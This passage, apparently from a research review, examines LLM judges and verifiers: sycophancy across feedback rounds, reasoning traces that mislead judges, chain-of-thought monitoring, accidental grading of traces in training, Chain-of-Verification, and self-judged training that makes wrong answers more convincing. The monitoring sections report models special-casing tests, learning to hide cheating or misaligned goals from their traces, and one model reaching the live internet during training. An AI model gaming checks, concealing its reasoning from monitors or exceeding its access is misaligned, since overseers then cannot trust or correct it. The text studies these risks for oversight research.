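Most feedback loops last more than one round, and the bias seems to grow with the number of rounds. In Choi and colleagues' debates, the labels had a larger effect in the second round than in the first. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern under pressure from users. More turns, more feedback and more chances to revise made models more sycophantic, and pressure toward a false answer lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on average. This held for reasoning models too. The paper does not test models inside deployed agent frameworks.

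No 2026 experiment appears to directly measure how far models defer to one another when each evaluates the other's work. In the closest study, *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ten models wrote replies to people describing personal and workplace conflicts, and models also scored replies for sycophancy. The evaluators clearly distinguished replies designed to flatter from moderate ones, but they were outside readers and nobody was arguing with them. Kim and Khashabi's models also judged better from outside a dispute than as a party to it, so a critic that can spot flattery may still give in to an insistent generator.

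A critic's stated confidence may not reveal deference or stubbornness. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the confidence a model reports reflects how committed it is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. A developer who accepts only high-confidence verdicts may therefore be selecting the critics most committed to their earlier answers.

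## Judges that read the generator's reasoning

Kim and Khashabi's evaluators answered before they read the other side's argument. An evaluator that receives the generator's reasoning trace reads the argument for an answer before it has reached its own. The trace may contain the step where the work went wrong, which would make the error easier to find, but it may also contain several pages of fluent support for a mistake.

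### The same answers with and without a trace

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges decide whether an answer was right, once from the question and answer alone and once with the generator's reasoning trace added. The judges were not given the correct answer. The generators were DeepSeek-V3.1 and three sizes of Qwen3. Tu and colleagues class three of the ten judges, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as strong because of their size and their own success at answering questions. They class the other seven, all smaller open-weight models, as weak. Two datasets tested factual knowledge and two tested maths, with up to 500 questions from each.

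The table covers six judges on Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and got 23.2% of them right. In each cell, the first figure is without the trace and the second is with it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts on an evenly split set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 16%, 4% | 58%, 33% | 67%, 55% |
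| Llama-3.1-70B | 58%, 74% | 6%, 6% | 54%, 41% | 68%, 60% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19%, 57% | 25%, 15% | 79%, 53% | 78%, 64% |
| GPT-4o | 30%, 29% | 11%, 17% | 74%, 74% | 79%, 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45%, 23% | 9%, 25% | 63%, 76% | 73%, 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29%, 8% | 9%, 44% | 76%, 84% | 81%, 74% |

Tu and colleagues report mistaken approvals as a share of all answers. The false-positive rates in the first column are those figures divided by the share of answers that were wrong. The last column is the average of each judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers.

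All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers on both factual datasets when given the trace. GLM-4-Z1-32B gave more correct verdicts than any other judge when given only the answers, but adding the trace tripled its false-positive rate. The label "weak" therefore describes a model's knowledge better than its judging ability.

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use a reasoning trace as evidence, but their table supports this less well than their summary suggests. With the trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones. Over three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge that simply became stricter would give more correct verdicts. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the trace would have lowered Claude's accuracy from 81% to 74%. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only strong judge whose accuracy would have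 risen, by under three points. A developer may still want a stricter judge, since the share of right answers among those Claude accepted rose from 49% to 69%.

The instructions probably caused some of this strictness. Judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise. If a trace shows that the generator guessed, "uncertain" is a reasonable reply even when the guess was correct.

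The accuracy figures for GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, are misleading in the opposite direction, because they make the trace look more helpful than it was. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the problems, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right 94% of the time. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, it gave correct verdicts on 75.2% without the trace and 94.6% with it, but with the trace it approved 99% of the answers. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the trace. On a set of 140 harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the trace reduced its correct verdicts from 67.9% to 57.9%. None of the three strong judges improved on that set either.

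### What makes a trace persuasive

The traces in the table came from a small model. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, the strong judges lost their advantage. GPT-4o's false-positive rate on factual questions rose from 17% to 87%, DeepSeek's own from 18% to 94%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12% to 63%. Traces from Qwen3-8B had little effect on GPT-4o, and those from Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B raised its false-positive rate by only six or seven points. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well organised even when they lead to a wrong answer. If they're right, a better judge offers limited protection, because generators are improving too.

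One of their examples shows how an early mistake can lead to a persuasive trace. Asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was, Qwen3-8B first assigned the song to the wrong album. It then wrote a story around a woman called Amanda Kessel, whom it described as a fan involved in the video. The correct answer was Lisa Stelly. The trace was internally consistent, so a judge that didn't know the answer had no reason to object.

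To find out which features of a trace matter, Tu and colleagues inserted four sentences at the start of each one, stating general-knowledge facts unrelated to the question, such as the length of the Earth's orbit and the number of bones in an adult skeleton. Qwen3-8B's approval rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. The same sentences at the end of the trace had a much smaller effect on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. Making one of the sentences false usually lowered approval a little further, but making all four false didn't consistently lower it more. For GPT-4o, approval was higher with four false sentences than with four true ones.

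Tu and colleagues call the first effect a loss of fluency, though loss of relevance might be a better name, since the inserted sentences are fluent. They report only approval rates here, so the test doesn't show whether judges became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't, because 44.8% of the answers were right and it rejected nearly every answer. The inserted sentences contain no information about the answer, but a judge might reasonably take them as a sign that the generator was malfunctioning.

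In the same experiment, a fresh session did not help the two smaller Qwen3 models when the judge also received the trace. Tu and colleagues had the models answer and then judge themselves in a single response, and Qwen3-8B approved 61.4% of its own answers. As a separate judge, it approved 61.7% with the trace and 53.7% without it. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, but the trace made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B. The answers were only a few words long, so these results may not hold for longer work such as patches.

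All these judges had to give their verdict immediately, without reasoning. A judge that could work through the trace line by line might do better, as might one that had to commit to its own answer first (commit-first judging).

### Finding what the output hides

Safety researchers have a different reason to read traces. A program may pass every test because the model that wrote it special-cased the tests, and this is often obvious from the trace even when it isn't from the finished code.

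OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour that matter to the developer. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds, with 24 environments in total. Some change the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict outcomes that a program can measure, such as cheating on a coding task.

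In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI plots the results with a score called G-mean². In its standard form, this is the share of real cases that a monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone:

G-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, so added suspicion alone can't produce a high score. In the previous experiment, it could have raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct verdicts. Longer traces made models easier to monitor. Monitors also improved when they did more reasoning themselves. When they monitored OpenAI's o4-mini, they improved faster with extra reasoning if they could see its trace than if they saw only its actions and outputs.

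The two groups asked their evaluators different questions, which may be why the results seem to contradict those of Tu and colleagues. A trace can help show whether a model used a hint, because the model wrote it while reaching its answer. But when the question is about the world, such as whether Toyota first came to the United States in 1957, the trace contains only what the model believed. A similar difference may explain why the reviewers in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, who had to decide whether a result was right, gained less from seeing an agent's record of its steps.

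Traces leave things out even when the question is about the process. OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect sycophantic reasoning. In a feedback loop, the trace may therefore not show that a generator changed a sound draft out of sycophancy toward its critic.

OpenAI recovered some missing information by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, with the original trace still in context. The model's reasoning about this question helped the monitor considerably more than its reply did. Shared context helps in these preliminary results because a model that can still see its earlier reasoning may write down something it had left out.

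Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two simpler measurements. Legibility is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored well on both. Neither measures whether the reasoning is correct, so a trace can get full marks and still lead to a wrong answer. A model can also write a trace that misleads its reader, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls for tests of whether models can do this deliberately.

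### Reading a trace and rewarding it

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a grader (often another language model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the answer, training shapes the model's written reasoning, or trace, mainly by favouring reasoning that leads to good answers. If the grader also sees the trace, any wording in it that raises the score becomes more likely too. A model that loses marks for writing "I'll special-case the tests" may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without saying so in the trace.

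OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, sets out early guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run. One is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and don't cover deployment. They also recommend penalising models that exploit their test environments, so under these rules the penalty has to depend on what the model did.

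Other models can still read the trace as long as their verdicts aren't used as rewards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI has reviewer models examine reasoning and tool use in all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and alert a person when something looks wrong. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The system also uses probes of the model's internal activity, so the detection can't be credited to the traces alone.

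OpenAI and Anthropic have both broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account of how graders gained access to reasoning traces during the training of several recent models. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built a system to detect such access and ran it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. According to the review, Anthropic had exposed traces in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

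OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed about the same over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change, but did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research, a safety organisation that saw an early draft, mostly agrees. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused, and puts the chance that training suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similar warning signs at perhaps 3%. The remaining worry is about rare events. If the model mentioned a goal of seizing power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those, that would be 1.5% × 0.1%, or 15 attempts in a million (the review's own figure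 is ten times too high). Neither of OpenAI's checks would necessarily detect this. Yet a frontier training run is so large that even this share could be more training than most experiments on the subject have used. Outsiders would need to know the size of the run to settle the question, and OpenAI hasn't published it.

The review distinguishes between losing evidence of a model's bad goals and losing evidence of its harmful actions. A model that had learned not to mention a bad goal would probably still reveal a harmful action in its trace, because it would have to plan the action. So the monitor might still catch harmful actions while developers lost their early evidence that something was wrong with the model.

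Hiding the trace from graders doesn't fully protect it. Redwood Research notes that training on outputs alone can also change traces, and that models trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its habits. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported on two indirect warning signs. Models' ability to reason without writing a trace improved as base models became better at predicting text, and reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase models' ability to control what their traces contain. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Its 2025 study had found no material loss of monitorability over two large training runs but warned that larger runs might differ.

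Rewarding a trace isn't always harmful, however. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces for how much they reveal about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty (H) about the output:

I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

This method needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model has no grader's preferences to satisfy. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose traces had become less informative for different reasons, including training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward makes a trace a better guide to what the model will do, but it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a trace that predictably leads to a false answer could score well.

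### Evidence and advocacy

A trace is evidence for an answer only if it would probably have looked different had the answer been wrong. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds after reading = odds before × P(trace | answer right) / P(trace | answer wrong)

If a generator writes equally orderly traces for right and wrong answers, orderliness doesn't change the odds that an answer is right, and a judge should ignore it. Tu and colleagues' judges evidently didn't. When GPT-4o approved one of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers without seeing the trace, its approval multiplied the odds that the answer was right by about 5.5. When it saw the trace, its approval multiplied the odds by only 1.1, which made it almost useless as evidence.

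A particular step can move the fraction far from one if the judge can check it. A false calculation or an openly stated guess counts against an answer because both are more common in reasoning that leads to wrong answers. In an example from Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave 1958 as the year Toyota came to the United States, after noting in its trace that some sources might give 1957, the correct year. A judge that saw only "1958" would have had no sign that there was another date to look up.

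Evidence of misconduct in a trace is most reliable when the model needed to write the trace to do the task, because it could not have left out the incriminating part and still succeeded. The evidence is less reliable when the model could have done the task without a trace, or when a grader rewarded innocent-looking traces during training. Such training makes the traces of good and bad behaviour more alike, which moves the fraction back toward one.

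In the earlier invoice example, a trace stating that the prices exclude tax is good evidence that the code assumes this, but not that the assumption is right.

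## Checks that never see the draft

Tu and colleagues always gave their judges the generator's answer, with or without its trace. Some designs hide the answer from one stage of the check, although another stage still needs it.

### Answering questions without the draft

An early example is Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed to reduce hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. The same model carries out all four steps. It drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in the draft, answers those questions, and revises the draft. The variants differ in what the model sees in the later steps:

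| Variant | In view when the model answers the questions | How the model compares its answers with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft and all the questions, in the same prompt that writes the questions | During the final revision |
| Two-step | All the questions, without the draft | During the final revision |
| Factored | One question, without the draft or the other answers | During the final revision |
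| Factor and revise | One question, without the draft or the other answers | In a separate prompt for each question, before the final revision |

The final revision sees the draft and the new answers in every variant.

For example, when asked for politicians born in New York City, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. The checking question is "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" In the joint variant, the prompt also contains the list, which gives New York as her birthplace. Models tend to repeat what is already in their context, so the answer may well be New York again, and then nothing would prompt the revision step to remove her. In the factored variant, the prompt contains the question without the list, and the model answers Chicago. The revision step then receives both the list and this answer, and drops her. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate only the successful case.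 The joint failure follows from their reasoning but is not a recorded output.

Their measurements come from Llama 65B, an open-weight model from 2023, which they prompted with worked examples. One test had 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Without any checking, 17% of the names were right. The share rose to 29% with the joint variant, 36% with two-step and 32% with factored. On 55 harder lists based on Wikipedia categories, the figures were 12%, 15%, 21% and 22%. (The counts of right and wrong names for two-step on the harder lists imply about 49%, so at least one of the published figures there must be wrong.)

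The unchecked versions of the easier lists contained about 33 right names and 165 wrong ones in total. Joint checking left about 55 wrong names, factored checking 44 and two-step checking 38. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking the questions at all, and hiding the draft removed another 11 to 17 wrong names. Two-step and factored checking differed by only about six names, too few to say which is better. Each variant also lost about a third of the right names.

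For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues used FActScore, a program that looks up each stated fact and reports the share that its sources support. The last column below multiplies the unsupported share by the average number of facts, so it is approximate:

| Method | Facts supported | Facts per biography | Unsupported facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 55.9% | 16.6 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 5.0 |
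| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft from the answering step added 2.9 points. The separate comparison added another 7.7, although that step sees the draft's claim next to the new answer. Independent answers are evidently of limited use until a later step compares them carefully with the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't add the comparison to the joint variant, so it's unclear how much of the 7.7-point gain depends on the answers' independence.

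The prompts for comparison and revision label the new answers "From another source", even though the same model wrote them. Chen and colleagues found that models reject a false step more readily when it also appears outside their own reasoning, so this label may help too, though Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

### Questions that contain the claim

Llama often correctly answered questions about facts that it got wrong in its lists. Only about 17% of the names it listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions about individual names correctly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because recalling one person's birthplace is a different task from listing people born in a city.

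Open questions can also expose a false entry when the model answers them wrongly. If the model is wrong about Clinton's birthplace, the false entry survives only if the wrong answer happens to be New York, since most other wrong answers would conflict with the draft. However, wrong answers also remove right names. If 30% of the answers are wrong, one would expect to lose roughly a third of the right names.

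This advantage can disappear if the question contains the claim. When asked for the birth date of Fumio Kishida, a former Japanese prime minister, ChatGPT correctly gave July 29, 1957. When asked whether he was born on July 27, 1957, it said yes. On the harder lists, 22% of the names were correct after factored checking with open questions, compared with 19% with yes/no questions. With joint checking, the figure was 15% for both kinds of question, perhaps because the draft was in the context anyway. The differences are small and come from 55 lists, but they fit the examples.

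The answering call also shares the generator's weights. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification relies on the model's internal knowledge and may therefore confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. Jin and colleagues' medical-image models had this problem. Dhuliawala and colleagues' results on rare facts also support this concern. Factor and revise scored 71.4% overall, compared with 61.6% for PerplexityAI, an assistant that searches for sources, but PerplexityAI did better on the rarest facts.

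The draft still determines what the model checks, because one call turns the draft's claims into questions. If the draft omits a fact, no question will cover it. The method therefore resembles commit-first judging only for the individual facts the draft mentions.

### A verifier with one claim to attack

Many newer systems give verification to a separate agent. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a model and an agent system for long research and office tasks, in which a lead agent divides work among other agents, including verifiers. The previous version already ran its fact checkers and reviewers in contexts separate from the lead agent's. The developers reasoned that a verifier that sees the generator's full record is easily anchored by the same assumptions.

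They now argue that separation is necessary but not enough. If a verifier of similar ability solves the whole problem again, it produces another long chain of reasoning with its own errors. The lead agent then has two answers that may both be wrong, and the verifier's account can crowd out better evidence gathered elsewhere.

Their remedy, which they call asymmetric verification, makes the check narrower than the original task. The verifier receives one claim, the evidence for it, and the applicable delivery constraint (a requirement on the finished work, such as its format). It then tries to refute the claim, for example by looking for a counterexample, consulting a different kind of source, or checking names, dates, numbers and formulas. Its feedback identifies the contested claim, the failed check and the repair needed, so the lead agent can reopen only that part of the work.

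Suppose a report contains 50 claims, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. A second full report would then have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, chance of containing at least one error. Fifty narrow checks with the same 1% error rate would be just as likely to include a mistake, but each mistake would be easier to find and correct, because a false alarm concerns one claim and comes with its own evidence. The checks should also have a lower error rate if, as the developers argue, refuting a claim is easier than writing the report.

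However, one of the developers' own examples gives a reason to keep some second solutions. The task was to measure cell death in six microscope images, three of them from a control group, by comparing the intensity of a green stain with that of a blue one. Two agents measured the images separately, used different but defensible definitions of "intensity", and reached different conclusions about whether the groups differed. The first agent's averages were 84.2 for the control group and 88.4 for the treated group, with a p-value of 0.78. A verifier that received only this result and the measurements behind it could have confirmed every number without detecting that the conclusion depended on how the agent had defined "intensity".

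In another example, the system prepared a protein simulation. The final verifier confirmed that the coordinates of all 63,484 particles matched between two files, and it declared the package ready after all seven of its checks passed. Another agent had already found that the simulated protein's sequence differed from the original at 131 positions. The task's rules forbade changes to the affected files, so the system left the defect in place and disclosed it to the user. A verifier's approval covers only the properties it checks, so a narrow verifier can approve a package that has a known defect.

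*Apodex 1.1* does not include a test that removes the verifier and keeps everything else the same, or one that compares narrow verifiers with verifiers that solve the whole problem again. The nearest comparison is between a single agent and the full team. The team scored 54.3 on a finance benchmark, compared with 48.7 for the single agent, and solved 63.3% of a set of 60 research problems, compared with 55.0%, a difference of five problems. The team also adds delegation, parallel work and more computation, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from verification.

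The developers also scored how well the system worked through its tasks, on items marked 0, 1 or 2. The score for final verification rose by 0.8 from the previous version, but they state that these scores don't isolate the effect of any one component. They ran all the evaluations themselves, partly on benchmarks they had built. The argument for asymmetric verification is reasonable, but these evaluations don't test it.

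The verifier isn't fully isolated from the generator either. Unlike the answering call in factored Chain-of-Verification, it sees the claim, so it may tend to agree, as ChatGPT did with the wrong birth date. Telling it to attack the claim and having it use outside sources should reduce this risk. The lead agent also directs extra investigation to claims that look weak, disputed or important, so a mistake it doesn't suspect may get little scrutiny.

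The delivery constraint can also be wrong, because the system derives it from its own reading of the user's request. If the system misunderstood the request, the verifier will test the work against the wrong requirement.

### Requirements taken from the user's messages alone

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) addresses misread requests in chat. When an assistant misunderstands an early message, its mistaken answer stays in the conversation, and later answers can follow that mistake even after the user has corrected it.

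The paper's method adds an analyser that runs before the assistant's next answer. In the first stage, the analyser receives the system message and the user's messages, and writes a single specification of what the user wants. In the second stage, it receives this specification and the whole conversation, and lists what the assistant got right and what it needs to change. The system then appends the analysis to the conversation or uses it to build a new, cleaner conversation.

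To test the first stage, the researchers used problems from Lost in Conversation, a benchmark that splits a complete question into pieces, which a simulated user reveals over several turns. GPT-5-mini was both assistant and analyser. The researchers chose problems that it had often failed with the full conversation in view, so the success rates are low by design. In this test, the system appended the analysis and left the old messages in place:

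| What the analyser saw | Maths (20 problems) | Code (19) | Databases (25) | Solved out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No analyser | 60% | 16% | 4% | 16 |
| Two stages, the first without the assistant's messages | 80% | 53% | 32% | 34 |
| Two stages, both with the assistant's messages | 40% | 11% | 8% | 12 |
| One stage with the whole conversation | 55% | 21% | 4% | 16 |

Letting the first stage see the assistant's messages reduced the number of solved problems from 34 to 12. Each percentage comes from a single trial, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

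On maths and code, the contaminated two-stage analyser also did worse than the one-stage version. According to the paper, this is because the second stage treats the specification as the truth. In the earlier invoice example, suppose the user says that prices include tax but the assistant writes code that adds it. If the first stage sees the code, it may write "add tax to each price" into the specification. The second stage then finds that the code matches the specification and reports the code as correct. A one-stage analyser has no specification to rely on, so it can still detect that the code conflicts with what the user said.

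This explanation is plausible, but the difference it explains could easily be chance. The one-stage version solved 16 problems and the contaminated two-stage version solved 12. The one-stage version solved three more maths problems and two more code problems, but one fewer database problem. The finding that the contaminated analyser can be worse than no analyser could just as easily be chance, since that comparison is also 16 to 12.

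Telling the analyser not to rely on the assistant's assumptions didn't solve the problem. In a separate test, this first stage saw the whole conversation but had to note the source of each requirement and treat the assistant's interpretations as hypotheses. Success rates were 40% on maths, 13% on code and 31% on databases, compared with 80%, 40% and 54% when the first stage couldn't see the assistant's messages. There were only about 7 to 13 problems of each type, and some scores include an adjustment for unclear user messages.

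These experiments measure whether the assistant's next answer is right, not whether the analyser judged the earlier work correctly. The second stage, which does the judging, may have added little. The assistant solved 63% of the code problems and 40% of the database problems with the specification alone, compared with 53% and 32% when it also received the second stage's criticism. Each gap is about two problems, so the results don't show that the criticism did harm, but they don't suggest that it helped either.

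The maths result is also weaker evidence because the analyser sometimes solved the problem itself. In tests with three other models as the assistant, 47% of the maths analyses contained the answer, and the rest produced no gain. Analyses for code and databases rarely contained the answer, and the gains there were still 26 to 30 points without those that did.

Two larger tests that didn't select for difficulty also support the method as a whole, though they don't isolate the effect of hiding the assistant's messages from the first stage. Rebuilding the conversation from the specification and the work that the analyser judged correct raised success from 56.1% to 75.7% on 107 database problems and from 83% to 92% on 100 code problems. An ordinary summary of the conversation didn't help. On the database problems, success was 53.3% with one summarising call per turn and 47.7% with two. A summariser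 that wasn't told to look for errors flagged no assistant mistakes in 340 summaries. A faithful summary of a session may therefore pass the session's mistakes on to a critic.

In this design, the second stage still sees everything the assistant wrote, and in the main experiment both stages shared the assistant's weights. The first stage is better protected than the verifier in Apodex, whose constraint comes from the system's interpretation of the task. A developer could combine the two designs by extracting the constraints from the user's messages alone and giving them to a narrow verifier, but neither paper tests this.

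A specification extracted from the user's messages alone also works only if those messages contain the requirements. They do in Lost in Conversation, which made its conversations by splitting up complete questions. In real work, the assistant may propose a 60-second limit and the user may reply "yes, do that". An extractor that sees only the user's messages can't recover that limit. Farrag's reviewers needed the conversation to find agreed decisions of this kind.

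The problem is worse when an assistant uses tools, because the results appear only on its side of the conversation. In simulated telephone support calls, removing all the assistant's messages reduced success to zero for every model tested. The paper's method avoided this because its second stage still had access to the tool results, but it did no better than leaving the conversation unchanged. With GPT-5.4 as the assistant, the method's best version solved 57.9% of the tasks, compared with 68.4% for the unedited conversation.

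## Training a model against its own verdicts

The checks so far don't change the generator, even when a wrong answer gets past the evaluator. But developers also use a model's verdicts to train it. The model answers questions and judges its own answers, and training makes the kind of answer it approves more likely. The kinds of mistakes it tends to accept can then become more common.

Zhou studied this kind of training in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a preprint from July 2026. The judge ran in a separate call and saw only the question, the answer and a short trace, so it shared very little context with the generator. The two started with the same weights, and training then moved the generator toward whatever the judge approved.

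### Self-judged training on school maths

The main runs used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K's school maths questions. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. When it passed one answer to a question and failed another, the two formed a preference pair.

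Zhou trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). As *LongReward* (2024) sets out, DPO minimises this loss for each pair:

−log σ( β log[π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)] )

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. π(y) is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀(y) is the probability before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Zhou set to 0.1, scales the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a pair the judge ranked wrongly trains the model just as effectively as one it ranked correctly.

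Zhou measured the model's accuracy by checking its final answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the known answers. Neither the generator nor the judge saw the known answers, and the comparison did not influence training.

Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Accuracy was low because Zhou switched off the model's reasoning and asked for only a final answer and a brief trace. When allowed to reason, the same model solves 93% of these problems.

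### How far a pass rate can drift from accuracy

Let a be the generator's accuracy, T the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and F its false-positive rate. The judge passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so

pass rate = a × T + (1 − a) × F

Before training, a was 0.209, T was 0.964 and F was 0.651, which gives

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716

The second product is 0.515, so about 72% of the judge's approvals were for wrong answers before training. In the run that Zhou describes as the most conservative, training raised F to 0.906 and left T almost unchanged, so the extra approvals went to wrong answers.

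The judge–truth gap is the pass rate minus accuracy. Subtracting a from the formula gives

gap = (1 − a) × F − a × (1 − T) ≤ 1 − a

With accuracy at 0.20, the gap can't exceed 0.80, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. The gap reached 0.74. No experiment could contradict this bound, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The bound is still useful because it shows that a self-judged score can mislead most on problems the generator usually gets wrong.

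The judge's weights might also have changed during training and made it more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou gave the trained model's answers to the original judge. On 128 of the test questions, the number of wrong answers had hardly changed, but the original judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers, up from 65%. With the 8B version of the model, the acceptance rate rose from 44% to 93%. The wrong answers had become more convincing. Those the judge accepted were neatly structured and shorter on average than before, but their arithmetic was wrong.

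In a control experiment, Zhou kept DPO and the same questions but rewarded exact matches with the known answers. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap changed by less than 0.01. The inflation therefore came from using the judge as the reward.

### Why adding judges didn't help

A developer might expect judges from other companies to notice what the model's own judge missed. Zhou had several of them mark the same answers, without using their verdicts in training. These figures come from the most conservative run:

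| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

Llama looks the most resistant, but after training it accepted 65% of right answers, down from 75%. Its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.6 before training and 1.1 afterwards.

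The strictest panel accepted an answer only when judges from all three families did, yet it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The average across three runs was 65%. Correlation between the judges explains little of this. In the conservative run, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent and their individual error rates were the same. The panel failed mainly because training had made the answers persuasive to each judge separately. A panel can also fail because its judges make the same mistakes. In Zhou's test on programming problems, before any training, three judges all accepted 16% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

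When the whole panel served as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. Approval from a judge whose verdicts were not used in training is therefore weak evidence that a self-trained model has improved.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, the pass rate rose clearly in only three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

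### Committing to an answer first

Zhou then changed how the judge reached its verdict and compared the versions on 128 test questions, of which the trained model got roughly 90 wrong. Zhou told one version to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was unsure. It accepted about 64 of the 90 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 0.719. That is better than the ordinary judge's 0.89 but still very poor.

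The commit-first version also had the candidate (the answer it was judging) in its context. But it had to write down its own answer in a fixed form before comparing the two, and it could accept the candidate only if they matched. Its false-positive rate was 0.012, meaning it accepted about one wrong answer. When Zhou hid the candidate and tested on all 1,319 questions, the rate was again 0.012, and the judge accepted 97% of the right answers.

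These results suggest that seeing the candidate does little harm if the judge's verdict has to follow from an answer it has already committed to. A judge that is only told to recompute the answer can skip the work, or adjust it until it agrees with the candidate, and still return a high score. Under the commit-first rule, a candidate with a plausible explanation gets no credit unless its answer matches the judge's.

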